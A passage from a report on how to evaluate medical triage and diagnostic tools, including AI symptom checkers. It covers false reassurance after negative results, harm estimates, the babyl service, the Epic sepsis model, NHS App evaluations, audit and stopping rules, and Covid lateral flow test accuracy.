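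The few figures in the review are hard to interpret. In a study of 242 people with bowel cancer, diagnosis took 10.2 months for those who had first received a non-cancer diagnosis and 2.4 months for the rest. But an initial misdiagnosis delays the correct one even if the patient comes back the following week, so reassurance can't account for the whole gap. Among 155 people with head and neck cancer whose first visit had ended in an all-clear, half waited more than three weeks before returning and a tenth waited more than four months. The review doesn't report how long similar patients would have waited without an all-clear. Most of these people were also recalling their decisions after a cancer diagnosis, which can change what they remember.

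In *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, Renzi, Whitaker and colleagues (2016) reduced the problem of hindsight by interviewing people who had symptoms but no cancer diagnosis. They surveyed 2,042 patients aged 50 or over and interviewed 62 who had reported a warning symptom for at least three months. Again, some participants trusted an old test result more than their current symptoms, and others feared wasting the doctor's time. The earlier all-clear encouraged a smaller number to seek help promptly.

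In this study, 42% of participants had waited at least three months before seeking help, but that is not the rate of false reassurance, because the researchers had selected people with persistent symptoms and some would have waited anyway. The interviewers also told participants that some people wait after earlier investigations, then asked whether they had experienced something similar, which may have prompted a few to agree.

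Studies of bowel cancer screening are more encouraging. *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* (Barnett, Weller and colleagues, 2016) reports on six focus groups with 35 people who had recently had a negative result. Participants generally expected to see a GP if symptoms persisted, though some thought they would wait a little longer than they would have without the test. They more readily predicted delay in other people than in themselves. These were intentions, and people with real symptoms may behave differently.

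*The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* (Barnett, Weller and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 26 people who had developed bowel cancer after a negative result. Most had not thought about the result when their symptoms began, and most believed they had seen a doctor within days or weeks. A smaller group had played down their symptoms because of the result. One woman who thought she had a fissure assumed that screening would have revealed anything worse. In this group, other things such as holidays and caring for a spouse also contributed to the delay.

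These interviews show how an all-clear can delay care, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose participants for their experiences and had no comparison group.

### Looking for the delay in numbers

For their 2000 review, *False-negative results in screening programmes*, Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues screened 6,660 abstracts and found mostly anecdotal evidence. Only seven primary studies had figures on the medical consequences of a missed case, and most of the primary evidence was weak. They concluded that false negatives may delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer.

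*Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* (Cooper, Harvie and French, 2017) reviews nine studies that compared people who had received a negative result with people who had not been screened. The differences were typically small, and few were statistically significant. The review concludes that false reassurance should not count as a significant harm of screening. However, it assesses false reassurance by perceived risk, worry, lifestyle and self-rated health, which don't show whether people delay seeking help. Someone who smokes no more than before may still ignore a lump.

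Cancer records offer another way to look for a delay, but the result depends on which groups are compared. *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* (Gerrard, Garau and colleagues, 2025) covers 546 bowel cancers diagnosed within two years of screening in one Scottish region. Of these, 257 followed a negative result. About 54% of those 257 were at a late stage, compared with 38% of the cancers that screening detected. Two years after diagnosis, 23.0% of the patients with a negative result had died, compared with 10.8% of the others. The researchers suggest that a negative result may have falsely reassured some patients.

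That comparison can't isolate the effect of reassurance. Screening is meant to find cancers before they cause symptoms, so the people whose cancers it missed would have done worse even if they had seen a doctor on the first day of symptoms. Early detection also lengthens measured survival, even for a patient who dies on the same date, because survival is counted from diagnosis. *Positive impact of a faecal-based screening programme on colorectal cancer mortality risk* reports that the death rate after a missed cancer was 1.74 times the rate after a detected one, and 1.55 times (95% interval 0.96 to 2.50) after adjustment for this effect.

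A fairer comparison is with people who had no recent test and whose cancers were found through symptoms. *Severity and risk factors of interval breast cancer in Queensland, Australia* reports both comparisons for women with breast cancer. The odds of late-stage disease for women with a recent negative mammogram were 3.5 times as high as for women whose cancers were found by screening, but 25% lower than for women who had not been screened in the previous two years.

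Other programmes give similar results. In *The Impact of a Six-Year Existing Screening Programme*, a study of bowel screening in Flanders, five-year survival was 94% for cancers found by screening. It was between 62% and 68% for each of the other groups with cancer, who had tested negative, declined the test or never been invited. A Norwegian study, cited in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, compared women whose breast cancer was missed at screening or developed afterwards with women who had breast cancer but had not yet been invited. Survival was almost identical (hazard ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.15).

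Reassurance therefore seems unlikely to cause large harm on average in these programmes. But people who attend screening may be quicker to see a doctor about anything, which could hide a modest delay.

The finding may not apply to triage either, because screening invites people who feel well, while people open a triage app because something is wrong. In research cited by Renzi and colleagues, women who had found a breast lump themselves tended to examine their breasts less after a benign result, while those whose problem was found by the health service tended to examine them more. An all-clear may therefore be more reassuring to people who noticed the problem themselves.

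### When the doctor is reassured

Two studies of patients with symptoms resemble triage more closely, because a doctor had to decide what to do after a negative result. Högberg, Karling and colleagues (2013), in *Immunochemical faecal occult blood tests in primary care*, traced every case of bowel cancer or advanced precancerous growth in one Swedish county over five years. Of the 323 patients who had first gone to primary care, 215 took a test for hidden blood in the stool, and 25 of those 215 tested negative.

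Diagnosis took longer for those 25 patients. Doctors diagnosed 64% of them after an emergency admission, compared with 23% of patients with a positive test and 26% of those with no test. Yet the study estimated that 99.7% of negative results were correct, so a doctor who relied on one would almost always have been right.

Högberg and colleagues think the negative results probably misled doctors. The study can't rule out other explanations, since some patients may have put off returning, and tumours that don't bleed may differ from those that do.

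The findings in *Faecal Immunochemical Test Impact on Prognosis of Colorectal Cancer* (Fernández de Castro, Baiocchi Ureta and colleagues, 2022) appear more encouraging. The researchers followed 589 Spanish patients with symptoms and bowel cancer. Diagnosis took an average of 273 days after a negative test and 155 days after a positive one, but they found no difference in cancer stage or five-year survival between the two groups.

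Only 15 of those patients had a negative test, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. It also excluded anyone admitted to hospital during diagnosis. In the Swedish county, that rule would have removed most patients with a negative test, including those whom the delay may have harmed most. *Impact of the faecal immunochemical test on colorectal cancer survival* included 49 patients with an earlier negative test. Only 6% of their cancers were at the earliest stage, compared with 18% in the main comparison group, though the difference in survival was not statistically significant.

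A low urgency rating could mislead staff in the same way. In the skin disease experiment described earlier, physicians abandoned a correct answer in about a third of cases when the AI gave a wrong one. A receptionist, with less training, may find it harder to overrule the tool.

A service could measure the delay caused by false reassurance by hiding the tool's rating from staff for a random half of requests. It would then compare waits among patients whom the tool had rated as low urgency but who turned out to need urgent care. If these patients waited four hours on average when staff could see the rating and two hours when it was hidden, showing the rating would have added two hours to their average wait.

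### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate of the harm from missed emergencies multiplies three numbers:

people seriously harmed = *N* × *d* × *h*

*N* is the number of people with an emergency whom the tool wrongly reassures. *d* is the share of them who delay because of the advice, not counting anyone who would have stayed at home anyway. *h* is the share of those delays that cause serious harm. The table gives low, middle and high assumptions for a million contacts that include 10,000 emergencies.

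| | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*: people wrongly reassured | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3 |
| *d*: share who delay because of the advice | 10% | 20% | 40% | 4 |
| *h*: share of delays that cause serious harm | 1% | 5% | 30% | 30 |
| People seriously harmed | 0.5 | 10 | 180 | 360 |

For a service as busy as NHS 111, the middle column implies about 180 people seriously harmed each year, the low column nine, and the high column about 3,300.

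The values for *N* correspond to sensitivities of 95%, 90% and 85%, and a measurement from a good accuracy study could replace them. The values for *d* are guesses with a little support. The high value is close to the 38.5% of Ada users in Portugal who had planned an emergency department visit and then chose less urgent care, but few of those users can have had an emergency that the tool missed.

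Researchers could measure *d* by recording what people plan to do before and after they see the advice. If *d* is 20%, they would need about 60 missed emergencies to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. At one missed emergency per 892 reassured people, they would have to follow up about 54,000 reassured people.

The least certain number is *h*, because it depends on the illness and the length of the delay. Waiting a day could kill someone with the severe asthma that ChatGPT Health under-triaged, while many other patients would suffer no lasting harm from the same delay. Researchers cannot ethically assign patients to wait, so they have to compare people who happened to arrive early with people who happened to arrive late. The sickest patients often arrive first, which can make delay look harmless or even beneficial.

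An auditor who uses a single average for *h* can also miss a dangerous change in the tool. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 missed emergencies are fast-moving illnesses in which half of all delays cause serious harm, while only 1% of delays do so in the other 900. If 20% of people delay because of the advice, about 12 come to serious harm. An update then reduces missed emergencies to 800, but 200 of them are now fast-moving. The supplier could announce 20% fewer misses, although the number of people seriously harmed would rise to about 21.

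The estimate leaves out the harm to people who ignore later symptoms and to patients whom staff put at the back of the queue. It also leaves out the benefit to people whom the tool sends to hospital sooner than they would otherwise have gone. A service that claims its tool is safe overall needs figures for all of these.

### Advice on when to come back

The usual remedy for false reassurance is to tell people when and how to seek help again, which doctors call safety netting. Renzi and colleagues describe four parts: admitting that the diagnosis is uncertain, naming the symptoms to watch for, explaining how to get help and describing how the illness is expected to develop. A triage app might tell someone with stomach pain that a stomach bug is likely but that it is too early to rule out appendicitis. It could add that the pain should ease within two days, and to go to an emergency department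 if it gets worse or moves to the lower right side.

Their interviews suggest that people also need to know they are welcome to return. Someone an app has twice sent to a pharmacist may hesitate to ask a third time, even if they don't believe the symptom is harmless.

Some evidence links return advice to shorter delays. In the study of 242 people with bowel cancer, diagnosis took 3.4 months when the doctor had explained the next steps at the first visit and 8.2 months when the doctor had not. But doctors who explain the next steps may also be quicker to order tests, so the advice may account for only part of the difference.

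Patients also respond to such advice differently. One man Barnett and colleagues interviewed after his cancer diagnosis had promptly seen his GP about bleeding because the screening leaflet had told him not to ignore it. Another remembered a similar warning but treated his negative result as "another excuse not to go".

Some people never take in the warning that comes with a result. In a focus group on bowel screening, a researcher read out the relevant paragraph of the result letter, and one woman said it had not sunk in. Barnett and colleagues found that some people who had taken part in screening for years no longer read everything they received. App users who see the same warning under every answer may also stop reading it, especially if it follows a mild opening recommendation. An auditor should therefore check what people remember, for example by phoning a sample of users the next day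 and asking what would make them seek help.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to receive return advice, so they can't show that it works. A national service could run such a trial by giving half of its reassured users a standard warning and the other half specific advice with a follow-up message the next day. Suppose 50% of people with missed emergencies would get care within 24 hours after the standard warning, and the specific advice and follow-up raised that to 70%. The trial would need about 186 missed emergencies, or about 166,000 reassured users at the rates in the example, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A service with NHS 111's volume would reach that number in about four days, though researchers would have to search hospital and death records for every user in the trial.

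## What can be learned from tools already in use

Few services run trials like these. Services usually judge a tool by information they already collect, such as complaints, satisfaction scores, and counts of calls or appointments before and after its introduction, but this information rarely reveals missed illness.

To complain about a missed emergency, a patient has to survive it, learn that the advice was wrong and blame the tool. Suppose half of the 1,000 people wrongly reassured in a million contacts learn they had an emergency, a fifth of those blame the tool, and a tenth of that group complain. The service would receive ten complaints. That number would double if the tool wrongly reassured twice as many people, but it could also double if the service introduced a new complaints form.

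Satisfaction surveys often arrive soon after the contact, when a wrongly reassured person may feel relieved. Even a later survey of 5,000 reassured people would include only about six with missed emergencies. If all six gave one star instead of five, the average score would fall by less than 0.005 stars.

Comparing emergency admissions before and after the launch reveals little at a single practice. If a practice normally has 200 admissions a month, chance alone will cause the count to vary by up to about 28 either way in most months, so five extra admissions caused by bad advice would not stand out.

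### Why a phone queue gets shorter

The 29% fall in the phone queue at the Sussex practice is a before-and-after figure of this kind, and queues respond strongly to small changes. In the simplest textbook model, calls arrive at random and one person answers them. If that person is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, then:

average number of callers waiting = *ρ*² / (1 − *ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.9, an average of 8.1 people are waiting. If the practice gets 3.5% fewer calls, *ρ* falls to about 0.87 and the average number waiting falls by 29%, to 5.7. A real practice has several lines, so its numbers will differ, but a busy one could shorten its queue a great deal by adding a receptionist for part of the morning.

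An auditor can separate the possible explanations by asking for other counts from the same months.

| Possible explanation | What else would have happened |
|---|---|
| Patients moved from the phone to the app | Total requests by phone, online and in person stayed about the same |
| The practice added staff or changed its phone system | Staff answered more calls per hour |
| The earlier month was unusually busy | Queues also shortened at nearby practices without the tool |
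| Patients gave up or went elsewhere | More callers hung up, or more patients went to pharmacies and emergency departments |
| The tool settled requests that used to need a call | Total staff time fell, and patients did not come back with the same problem |

Several of these can be true at once.

### Babyl in Rwanda

Babyl was a national phone health service run by a subsidiary of Babylon, the British company whose triage system scored 97% for safety on written cases. According to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Babyl delivered nearly 3.9 million "AI-supported triage consultations" between 2019 and 2023.

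That description overstates the role of AI. Babylon did not announce its AI triage tool in Rwanda until December 2021. Call-centre nurses used it to help choose questions and decide where to send each patient. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that babyl handled up to 4,000 consultations a day. Even at that rate, nurses could have used the tool in only about 2.6 million consultations before the service closed.

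The World Economic Forum and a Rwandan partner examined a chatbot triage tool in Rwanda for safety, accountability and transparency, three principles from a voluntary framework for health chatbots. HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022) describes the pilot. The Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* presents the findings as questions and answers with the service provider. Such answers can show which safeguards a provider says it has, but not how many emergencies its tool misses.

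*The Medium Matters* (Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues, 2025), a much stronger study, tested babyl's clinicians. Local people trained to act as patients with malaria or a respiratory infection made 1,071 calls to babyl and 1,461 visits to health facilities. Babyl's clinicians managed malaria about as well as clinicians who saw the patients in person, and were almost 30 percentage points more likely to manage the respiratory infection correctly. This is good evidence about phone consultations for two common illnesses, but the study did not measure what babyl's AI triage tool contributed.

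An auditor could use the same method on a triage service. Trained callers could describe the early signs of meningitis or a heart attack and record whether the service arranged urgent care. They would need a plan for cancelling any ambulance. The auditor would already know the right answer, so would not have to follow anyone up to learn the diagnosis. As with vignettes, the result would depend on which illnesses the auditor chose.

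For *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, Furere, Absolomon and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 192 people, including patients, health workers and the agents who helped people use babyl. They found that staff at health centres could not see babyl's consultation records and had no system for exchanging feedback with it. If a nurse at a health centre realised that babyl had misjudged an emergency, the call centre might never have found out.

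The parent company's finances are a better-supported explanation for babyl's closure than problems with its implementation. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* dates the closure to August 2023 and attributes it to those finances. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* reports that the parent company, Babylon, lost $221.4 million in 2022 and that two of its US subsidiaries had filed for bankruptcy. Furere and colleagues write that babyl halted in September 2023 for a redesign, and they conclude that implementation problems contributed. But they had finished collecting data that January, so their interviews can't establish why it closed.

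No published study appears to have measured how often babyl's AI tool missed an emergency. Neither the service's closure nor its millions of consultations are evidence of whether its triage was safe.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic supplies electronic record systems to US hospitals. Its sepsis model uses a patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

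| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity was 83%. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Among patients with no alert, 95% did not have sepsis, but neither did 93% of all patients. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of those with sepsis.

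Wong and colleagues at Michigan also calculated the chance that the model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. They found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% reported in Epic's own documents and the 50% expected from a coin toss. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, but moving the alert threshold would not improve the 63%, because that figure covers every possible threshold.

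In 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A later Michigan study (Kamran et al., 2024) suggested that the original model had partly been detecting doctors' suspicions. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they counted just the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The figure fell to 53% when they counted just the scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they already suspect a serious infection.

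Both studies came from one medical centre, so the model may have done better or worse elsewhere. But other hospitals already had the records they needed to check it. A triage service is harder to check, because many of its users go home and leave no record of what happened next.

### The NHS App and its evaluations

*Evaluating the national rollout of the NHS App in England* (Greaves, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app launched in 2019 with no planned national evaluation. The researchers' project, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, began in February 2020. Its data on app use ended in May 2021, and the report came out five years later.

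Greaves and colleagues found that uptake of the app was uneven. Registration rates were 25% lower in the most deprived practices than in the least deprived. They were 36% higher in the practices with the largest share of White patients than in those with the smallest. Use of the app to order prescriptions was also more than twice as high in practices with more White patients.

Greaves and colleagues did not have linked records for individual patients, so these figures describe practices. They can't show whether the poorer patients within a practice were the ones who had not registered, or why patients booked 57.8% more appointments through the app at the practices that were easiest to reach by phone. The app may have freed the phone lines, or well-run practices may have handled both the phones and the app well.

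The researchers could not test the app in an experiment, and it kept changing while they studied it. The whole country already had the app by the time anyone funded an evaluation, so there was no group without it to compare. The AI triage tool is not due to reach all the app's users until April 2028, so the NHS still has time to plan a comparison.

The Oxford and RAND Europe evaluation of AI triage, due to finish in January 2027, won't measure whether the tools improve patients' health. Shaw and colleagues plan to interview 25 to 30 patients, professionals and experts, and to accompany six to eight primary care staff as they use the tools, if possible at two NHS England pilot sites. They will then hold five workshops on what good AI triage would look like and write guidance for patients.

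This is a process evaluation, which examines how people use a tool and what helps or hinders them. It could find problems that an accuracy study would miss, such as staff who never open the urgent list or patients who give up because a form times out. But it does not aim to measure diagnostic accuracy, and its literature review excludes papers that report only sensitivity, specificity or similar measures. Shaw and colleagues also say it does not focus on metrics or evaluation frameworks.

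The evaluation is publicly funded, and its researchers work outside the NHS. It is meant to inform the Department of Health and Social Care, which helped set its scope. A minister could accurately say in 2027 that Oxford and RAND had evaluated AI triage in the NHS, but that would not be evidence that the tools recognise emergencies.

### Deciding what could go wrong

Before a service can monitor a tool, it has to decide which failures to look for. Xiaoxuan Liu, Ben Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out a method for this in *The medical algorithmic audit*. Auditors define what the tool is for, map how it fits into care, and collect documents about its design and earlier tests. They then test it, decide what to do about the faults they find, and check later whether the changes worked. The method needs both the developer, who knows how the tool works, and the health service, which knows how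 staff and patients use it.

While mapping the tool, the auditors list each way it could fail and rate how serious and how likely each failure is, and how easily someone would notice it. For a triage app, one entry might be "rates chest pain as routine when the patient writes in a second language". This would rank high because it could be fatal and the patient and the practice might both miss it.

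Auditors test a tool by looking for what patients have in common across its known errors, comparing results between groups of patients, and deliberately trying to make it fail. In a related audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays, researchers found that it made more mistakes when a patient's bones were already abnormal, for example because of Paget's disease.

An audit of this kind can show why a tool fails, but to measure how often it fails across a country, the service has to follow its users.

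### Linking advice to what happened next

Healthdirect, Australia's national health advice service, has a symptom checker that the public uses without human help. It has committed its clinical governance team to monitoring the checker against national quality and safety standards, according to a statement reproduced in APS AI Tracker's *Healthdirect Australia* (2026). To audit this commitment, an auditor would need to know which outcomes the team counts and what result would make it act.

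The first step is to store every piece of advice with the time, the tool's version and a patient identifier. The service then links these records to emergency department visits, hospital admissions and deaths within fixed periods, such as one, seven and 30 days. Greaves and colleagues also recommend following individual users over time, though they warn that barriers to linking personal data remain.

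A linked admission is not necessarily a missed emergency. Suppose one person in 500 is admitted to hospital in any week for a reason unrelated to the contact. Among the 892,000 people reassured in the earlier example, that would be about 1,800 admissions, more than the 1,000 emergencies the tool missed. Clinicians therefore have to read the original conversation and the hospital notes and judge whether the patient already needed urgent care at the time of the contact. They should do the same for people triaged by staff, without knowing whether the tool or staff triaged each patient.

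The second step is to contact a random sample of the people told to stay at home. The service can find more missed emergencies for the same effort by sampling high-risk groups more heavily. Suppose a tenth of those people, such as older people with chest or stomach pain, account for 600 of the 1,000 misses. A random sample of 10,000 from that group would include about 67 missed emergencies, compared with 11 in a sample of the same size drawn from everyone told to stay at home. The service would still need to sample the others and weight the results to represent all users.

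Third, the service should report these results by age, language, ethnicity and deprivation, because a national total can hide poor results in a small group. Suppose that 2% of contacts come from people who need an interpreter, and the tool catches 75% of their emergencies instead of 90%. In a million contacts, this group would have 200 emergencies, and the tool would miss 50 of them instead of 20. The national total of missed emergencies would rise only from 1,000 to 1,030. The group's own results would show the problem clearly, since with 200 emergencies the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 69% to 81%, well below 90%.

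The report should also cover people who don't use the tool, because patients who phone may wait longer if app users take the appointments the tool frees. The service can check this by comparing delayed emergencies per 1,000 registered patients, including those without the app.

### New versions and limits for stopping

The service should rerun its fixed set of test cases whenever the supplier changes the model, its instructions, its alert threshold or a practice's settings. It should also run them on a schedule, such as weekly, in case something changes without notice. If a new version passes, the service can first give it to a random 5% of users and compare their outcomes with everyone else's.

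The criteria for pausing the tool need to be set before the results arrive. Otherwise, the people who promoted it will be tempted to explain bad results away. But limits that are too sensitive will cause needless pauses. A weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²).

Suppose a region averages ten confirmed missed emergencies a week. If the service pauses the tool whenever a week has 22 or more, chance alone will trigger a pause in about 4% of years. If the true rate doubles to 20 a week, the count will reach 22 in about three weeks on average. If the rate rises only to 13, that will take more than a year.

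A running total can detect smaller increases in misses. Each week, the service adds the number of misses above 11 or subtracts the shortfall below 11, but never lets the total fall below zero. At ten misses a week, the total will usually stay near zero. At 13 a week, it will grow by about two a week and reach a limit of 30 after roughly 15 weeks. The service could use both rules, and also pause immediately after certain single events, such as a crisis message failing to appear for a suicidal user.

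These limits work only if someone independent of the tool's supplier and promoters can enforce them, whatever monitoring the law requires. The service also needs enough staff to take over when the tool stops. Babyl's closure shows that a national service can lose its supplier for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Releasing the tool in random order

A staged rollout can provide the comparison group that the NHS App lacked. In a stepped-wedge design, the health service divides the country into areas and randomly chooses when each one gets the tool. Until the last area gets it, researchers can compare areas with and without the tool in the same month. They can also compare each area before and after it gets the tool.

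Suppose the first areas get the tool in January, and delayed emergencies there rise from 1,000 per million contacts in autumn to 1,300 in winter. If the rate rises from 1,000 to 1,250 over the same period in areas still waiting for the tool, winter probably explains 250 of the extra 300, and the tool may have added about 50. An auditor who compared only the before and after figures from the first areas would attribute all 300 to the tool.

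Drawing lots to decide which areas go first matters because areas that volunteer may have more staff or better computer systems. NHS England has instead chosen London for its next 200,000 patients. Londoners are younger than people in much of England, so good results there may not hold in a coastal town with many retired people. The NHS could still randomise the order of practices within London, and then of the remaining regions.

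The gaps between stages have to be long enough for the results of one stage to affect the next. If the first areas produce 50,000 contacts in a month, the service would expect about 50 missed emergencies at the example's rate, and chance could easily make that 36 or 64. One month's data could therefore reveal a doubling, but not a rise of a fifth. Researchers would also need time to follow up the last patients and review their notes. If a new area joined every week, most of the country could have the tool before anyone knew whether the first areas were safe.

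## What mass testing of people shows

The British government began offering rapid Covid-19 tests to everyone in Liverpool without symptoms on 6 November 2020. The evaluation behind the tests came out five days later and concluded that they were accurate enough for people without symptoms, according to Research Professional News' *Innova test deployed in Liverpool is 'sensitive enough' for broader use*. By the end of the month, researchers in Liverpool had found that the test missed about half of the infections that a laboratory test detected.

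The rapid tests, called lateral flow tests, detect proteins from the virus on a swab and show a line on a strip within half an hour. The laboratory test, PCR, copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. It can find much smaller traces, but results often took more than a day.

### From 132 suppliers to four tests

The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned the evaluation from the government laboratory at Porton Down and the University of Oxford. Peto (2021), in *COVID-19*, reports that the department reviewed 132 suppliers and selected 64 devices. The evaluators had published their pass marks in advance. A device passed if it failed in fewer than 10% of attempts, had a specificity of at least 97%, and detected at least 60% of samples with a set low concentration of virus. Nineteen devices passed. By the time of Peto's paper, four had also passed tests on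 patients' samples, and others were still waiting.

The makers' figures would have been little help in choosing a device. *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 lateral flow device sensitivity* (Kulasegaran-Shylini, Bown and colleagues, 2025) compared those figures with government laboratory results for 86 devices. Sensitivity in the laboratory ranged from 32% to 83%, yet the makers of 73 of the devices claimed at least 85% in their instructions. Some makers may have tested people with more virus, which would raise their figures. But the researchers found no evidence of a correlation between the claims and the laboratory results, so a buyer had no reason to expect the device with the highest advertised sensitivity to be the best.

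Sensitivity also depended on who carried out the test. Peto gives these results for the Innova test, which was used in Liverpool, among people with a positive PCR.

| Who carried out the test | People with a positive PCR | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scientists | 198 | 156 | 78.8% |
| Trained health workers | 223 | 156 | 70.0% |
| Members of the public who had read instructions | 372 | 214 | 57.5% |

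Skill probably explains most of the difference in sensitivity between the scientists and the health workers. The health workers' samples contained somewhat less virus, but even with the scientists' mix of samples, their sensitivity would have been only about 72%. Peto gives no similar breakdown for the public, so some of the further drop could be due to who was tested. Conditions at each site also mattered, as the kit failed to give a result in 17% of tests at one school but in under 1% at three others.

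The evaluation included only 41 infected people without symptoms. The test detected 27 of them (66%), compared with 72% of infected people with symptoms. Peto reports no discernible difference, but with only 41 people, the true figure for those without symptoms could be from about 49% to 80%. The evaluators also tried the test in schools and the armed forces, but too few people there were infected for a standard accuracy study, as Lee and Peto explain in *Letter to the editor in response to a letter by Deeks* (2021). The government therefore knew that the test rarely gave false alarms in healthy people, but not how many infections it would miss among people who felt well.

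### Forty per cent in Liverpool

The test's developers had not certified it for people without symptoms. According to *Study‐design in pandemics*, academics at the University of Liverpool insisted on checking it against PCR in about 6,000 such people.

*Performance of the Innova SARS-CoV-2 antigen rapid lateral flow test* (García-Fiñana, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 5,869 adults at 48 testing sites. Each person took two swabs under supervision, within minutes of each other. Members of the armed forces processed the rapid test, and a laboratory ran PCR on the other swab without knowing the rapid result. Because everyone had both tests, the study avoided verification bias.

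The rapid test detected 28 of the 70 people with a positive PCR, a sensitivity of 40% (95% interval 29% to 52%). It gave three false positives among 5,434 people with a negative PCR. Negative rapid results were right 99.2% of the time, but 98.7% of the people with clear results on both tests had a negative PCR anyway. A negative rapid test lowered the chance that a person was infected only from about 1 in 79 to 1 in 130.

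The fall from the health workers' 70% was partly a spectrum effect, because infected people in Liverpool tended to have less virus. How much of the fall this explains depends on how the two studies measured the amount of virus. PCR laboratories report how many copying cycles they need to detect the virus, and more virus means fewer cycles. A result of 25 cycles meant about 100,000 copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre in Peto's evaluation, but only about 6,000 on the conversion used in Liverpool.

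Applying the health workers' detection rates to Liverpool's mix of patients gives an expected sensitivity of about 61% when matched by cycles, or 47% when matched by copies. The mix therefore explains between 30% and 75% of the fall in sensitivity. The rest could be due to chance, poorer swabs or the way staff processed the tests.

### Infected or infectious

In January 2021, critics of the UK's rollout of lateral flow tests asked the government to tell the public about the test's "extremely poor sensitivity" in people without symptoms (Medical Xpress, *UK government must urgently rethink lateral flow test roll out, warn experts*, 2021). They also wanted a review of the aims and full costs of testing schoolchildren, students, key workers and care home visitors. They pointed out that testing achieves nothing unless infected people isolate, which many could not afford to do.

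Defenders of the test objected to using PCR as the reference standard, because PCR can stay positive for an average of 17 days, and for much of that time a person is probably no longer infectious. If the purpose was to stop people infecting others, missing someone who had nearly recovered did little harm. A Cochrane review of rapid tests found an average sensitivity of 58% in people without symptoms, and the epidemiologist Irene Petersen made a similar objection to it in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated Cochrane review of studies*.

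There was no agreed reference standard for infectiousness. The Cochrane reviewers raised this problem themselves, according to *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests when used in mass testing*. Researchers can try to grow live virus from a swab, as they did for six rapid tests in *Comparative performance of SARS-CoV-2 lateral flow antigen tests*. In Liverpool, researchers used the amount of virus as a stand-in for infectiousness, and the result depended on the threshold they chose.

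| Who counts as a case in Liverpool | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a positive PCR | 28 of 70 | 40% | 29% to 52% |
| More than 10,000 copies per millilitre | 25 of 36 | 69% | 52% to 84% |
| More than 100,000 copies | 21 of 29 | 72% | 53% to 87% |
| More than 1 million copies | 10 of 11 | 91% | 59% to 99.8% |

Both sides could therefore quote a correct figure from the same study. The preliminary results had already produced conflicting accounts. The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) reported that the test missed three in ten cases with the highest viral loads, while *Sense and sensitivity* gives its sensitivity for the highest viral loads as 85.7%. García-Fiñana and colleagues had not set any cut-offs in their protocol, which left them open to the complaint in *Study-design in pandemics* that the criteria had changed.

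Contact-tracing data allow a rough estimate of how much transmission the test would catch. In NHS data that García-Fiñana and colleagues cite, 47% of infected contacts were linked to someone with a viral load of more than a million copies, 40% to someone with between 10,000 and a million, and 13% to someone with fewer. At Liverpool's detection rates for these groups, the test would have flagged the people linked to about 68% of the infected contacts. That is much higher than the 40% of infections it detected overall, but it still leaves about a third of transmission undetected.

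García-Fiñana and colleagues advise caution with this kind of inference. The tracing data came from people with symptoms, whose viral loads on the day of the PCR may have differed from those on the day they infected someone. The defenders' argument about recovered patients also doesn't apply to everyone with little virus, because some are at the start of an infection and may become highly infectious within 48 hours.

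The better target depends on how people use the result. A figure of 68% might be worth having if the aim is to find infectious people who would otherwise not have been tested. Every missed infection matters when deciding who can safely visit a care home, and García-Fiñana and colleagues advise against relying on a single test in that setting.

A triage supplier could have the same argument with its critics. If its tool misses 30 of 100 patients who needed care the same day, the supplier might reply that only five of the 30 ended up in intensive care. Identifying patients who will need intensive care could be a reasonable target, but only if the supplier had named it before seeing the results.

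### Twelve products on the same X-rays

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) is closer to AI triage. It scores how strongly each image suggests TB. People who score above a threshold go on to a confirmatory test, usually of their sputum, while those who score below it may go home without one.

When each maker publishes its own study, one product can look better than another because it was tested on patients who were easier to diagnose. Researchers can remove that advantage by running all the products on the same images. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* compared the products with two clinicians, using a molecular test for TB as the reference standard. The researchers set each product's threshold to match a clinician's sensitivity, then compared specificity. Six products did as well as the expert clinician.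 Most products did worse in people who had had TB before, and the make of X-ray equipment affected the performance of some.

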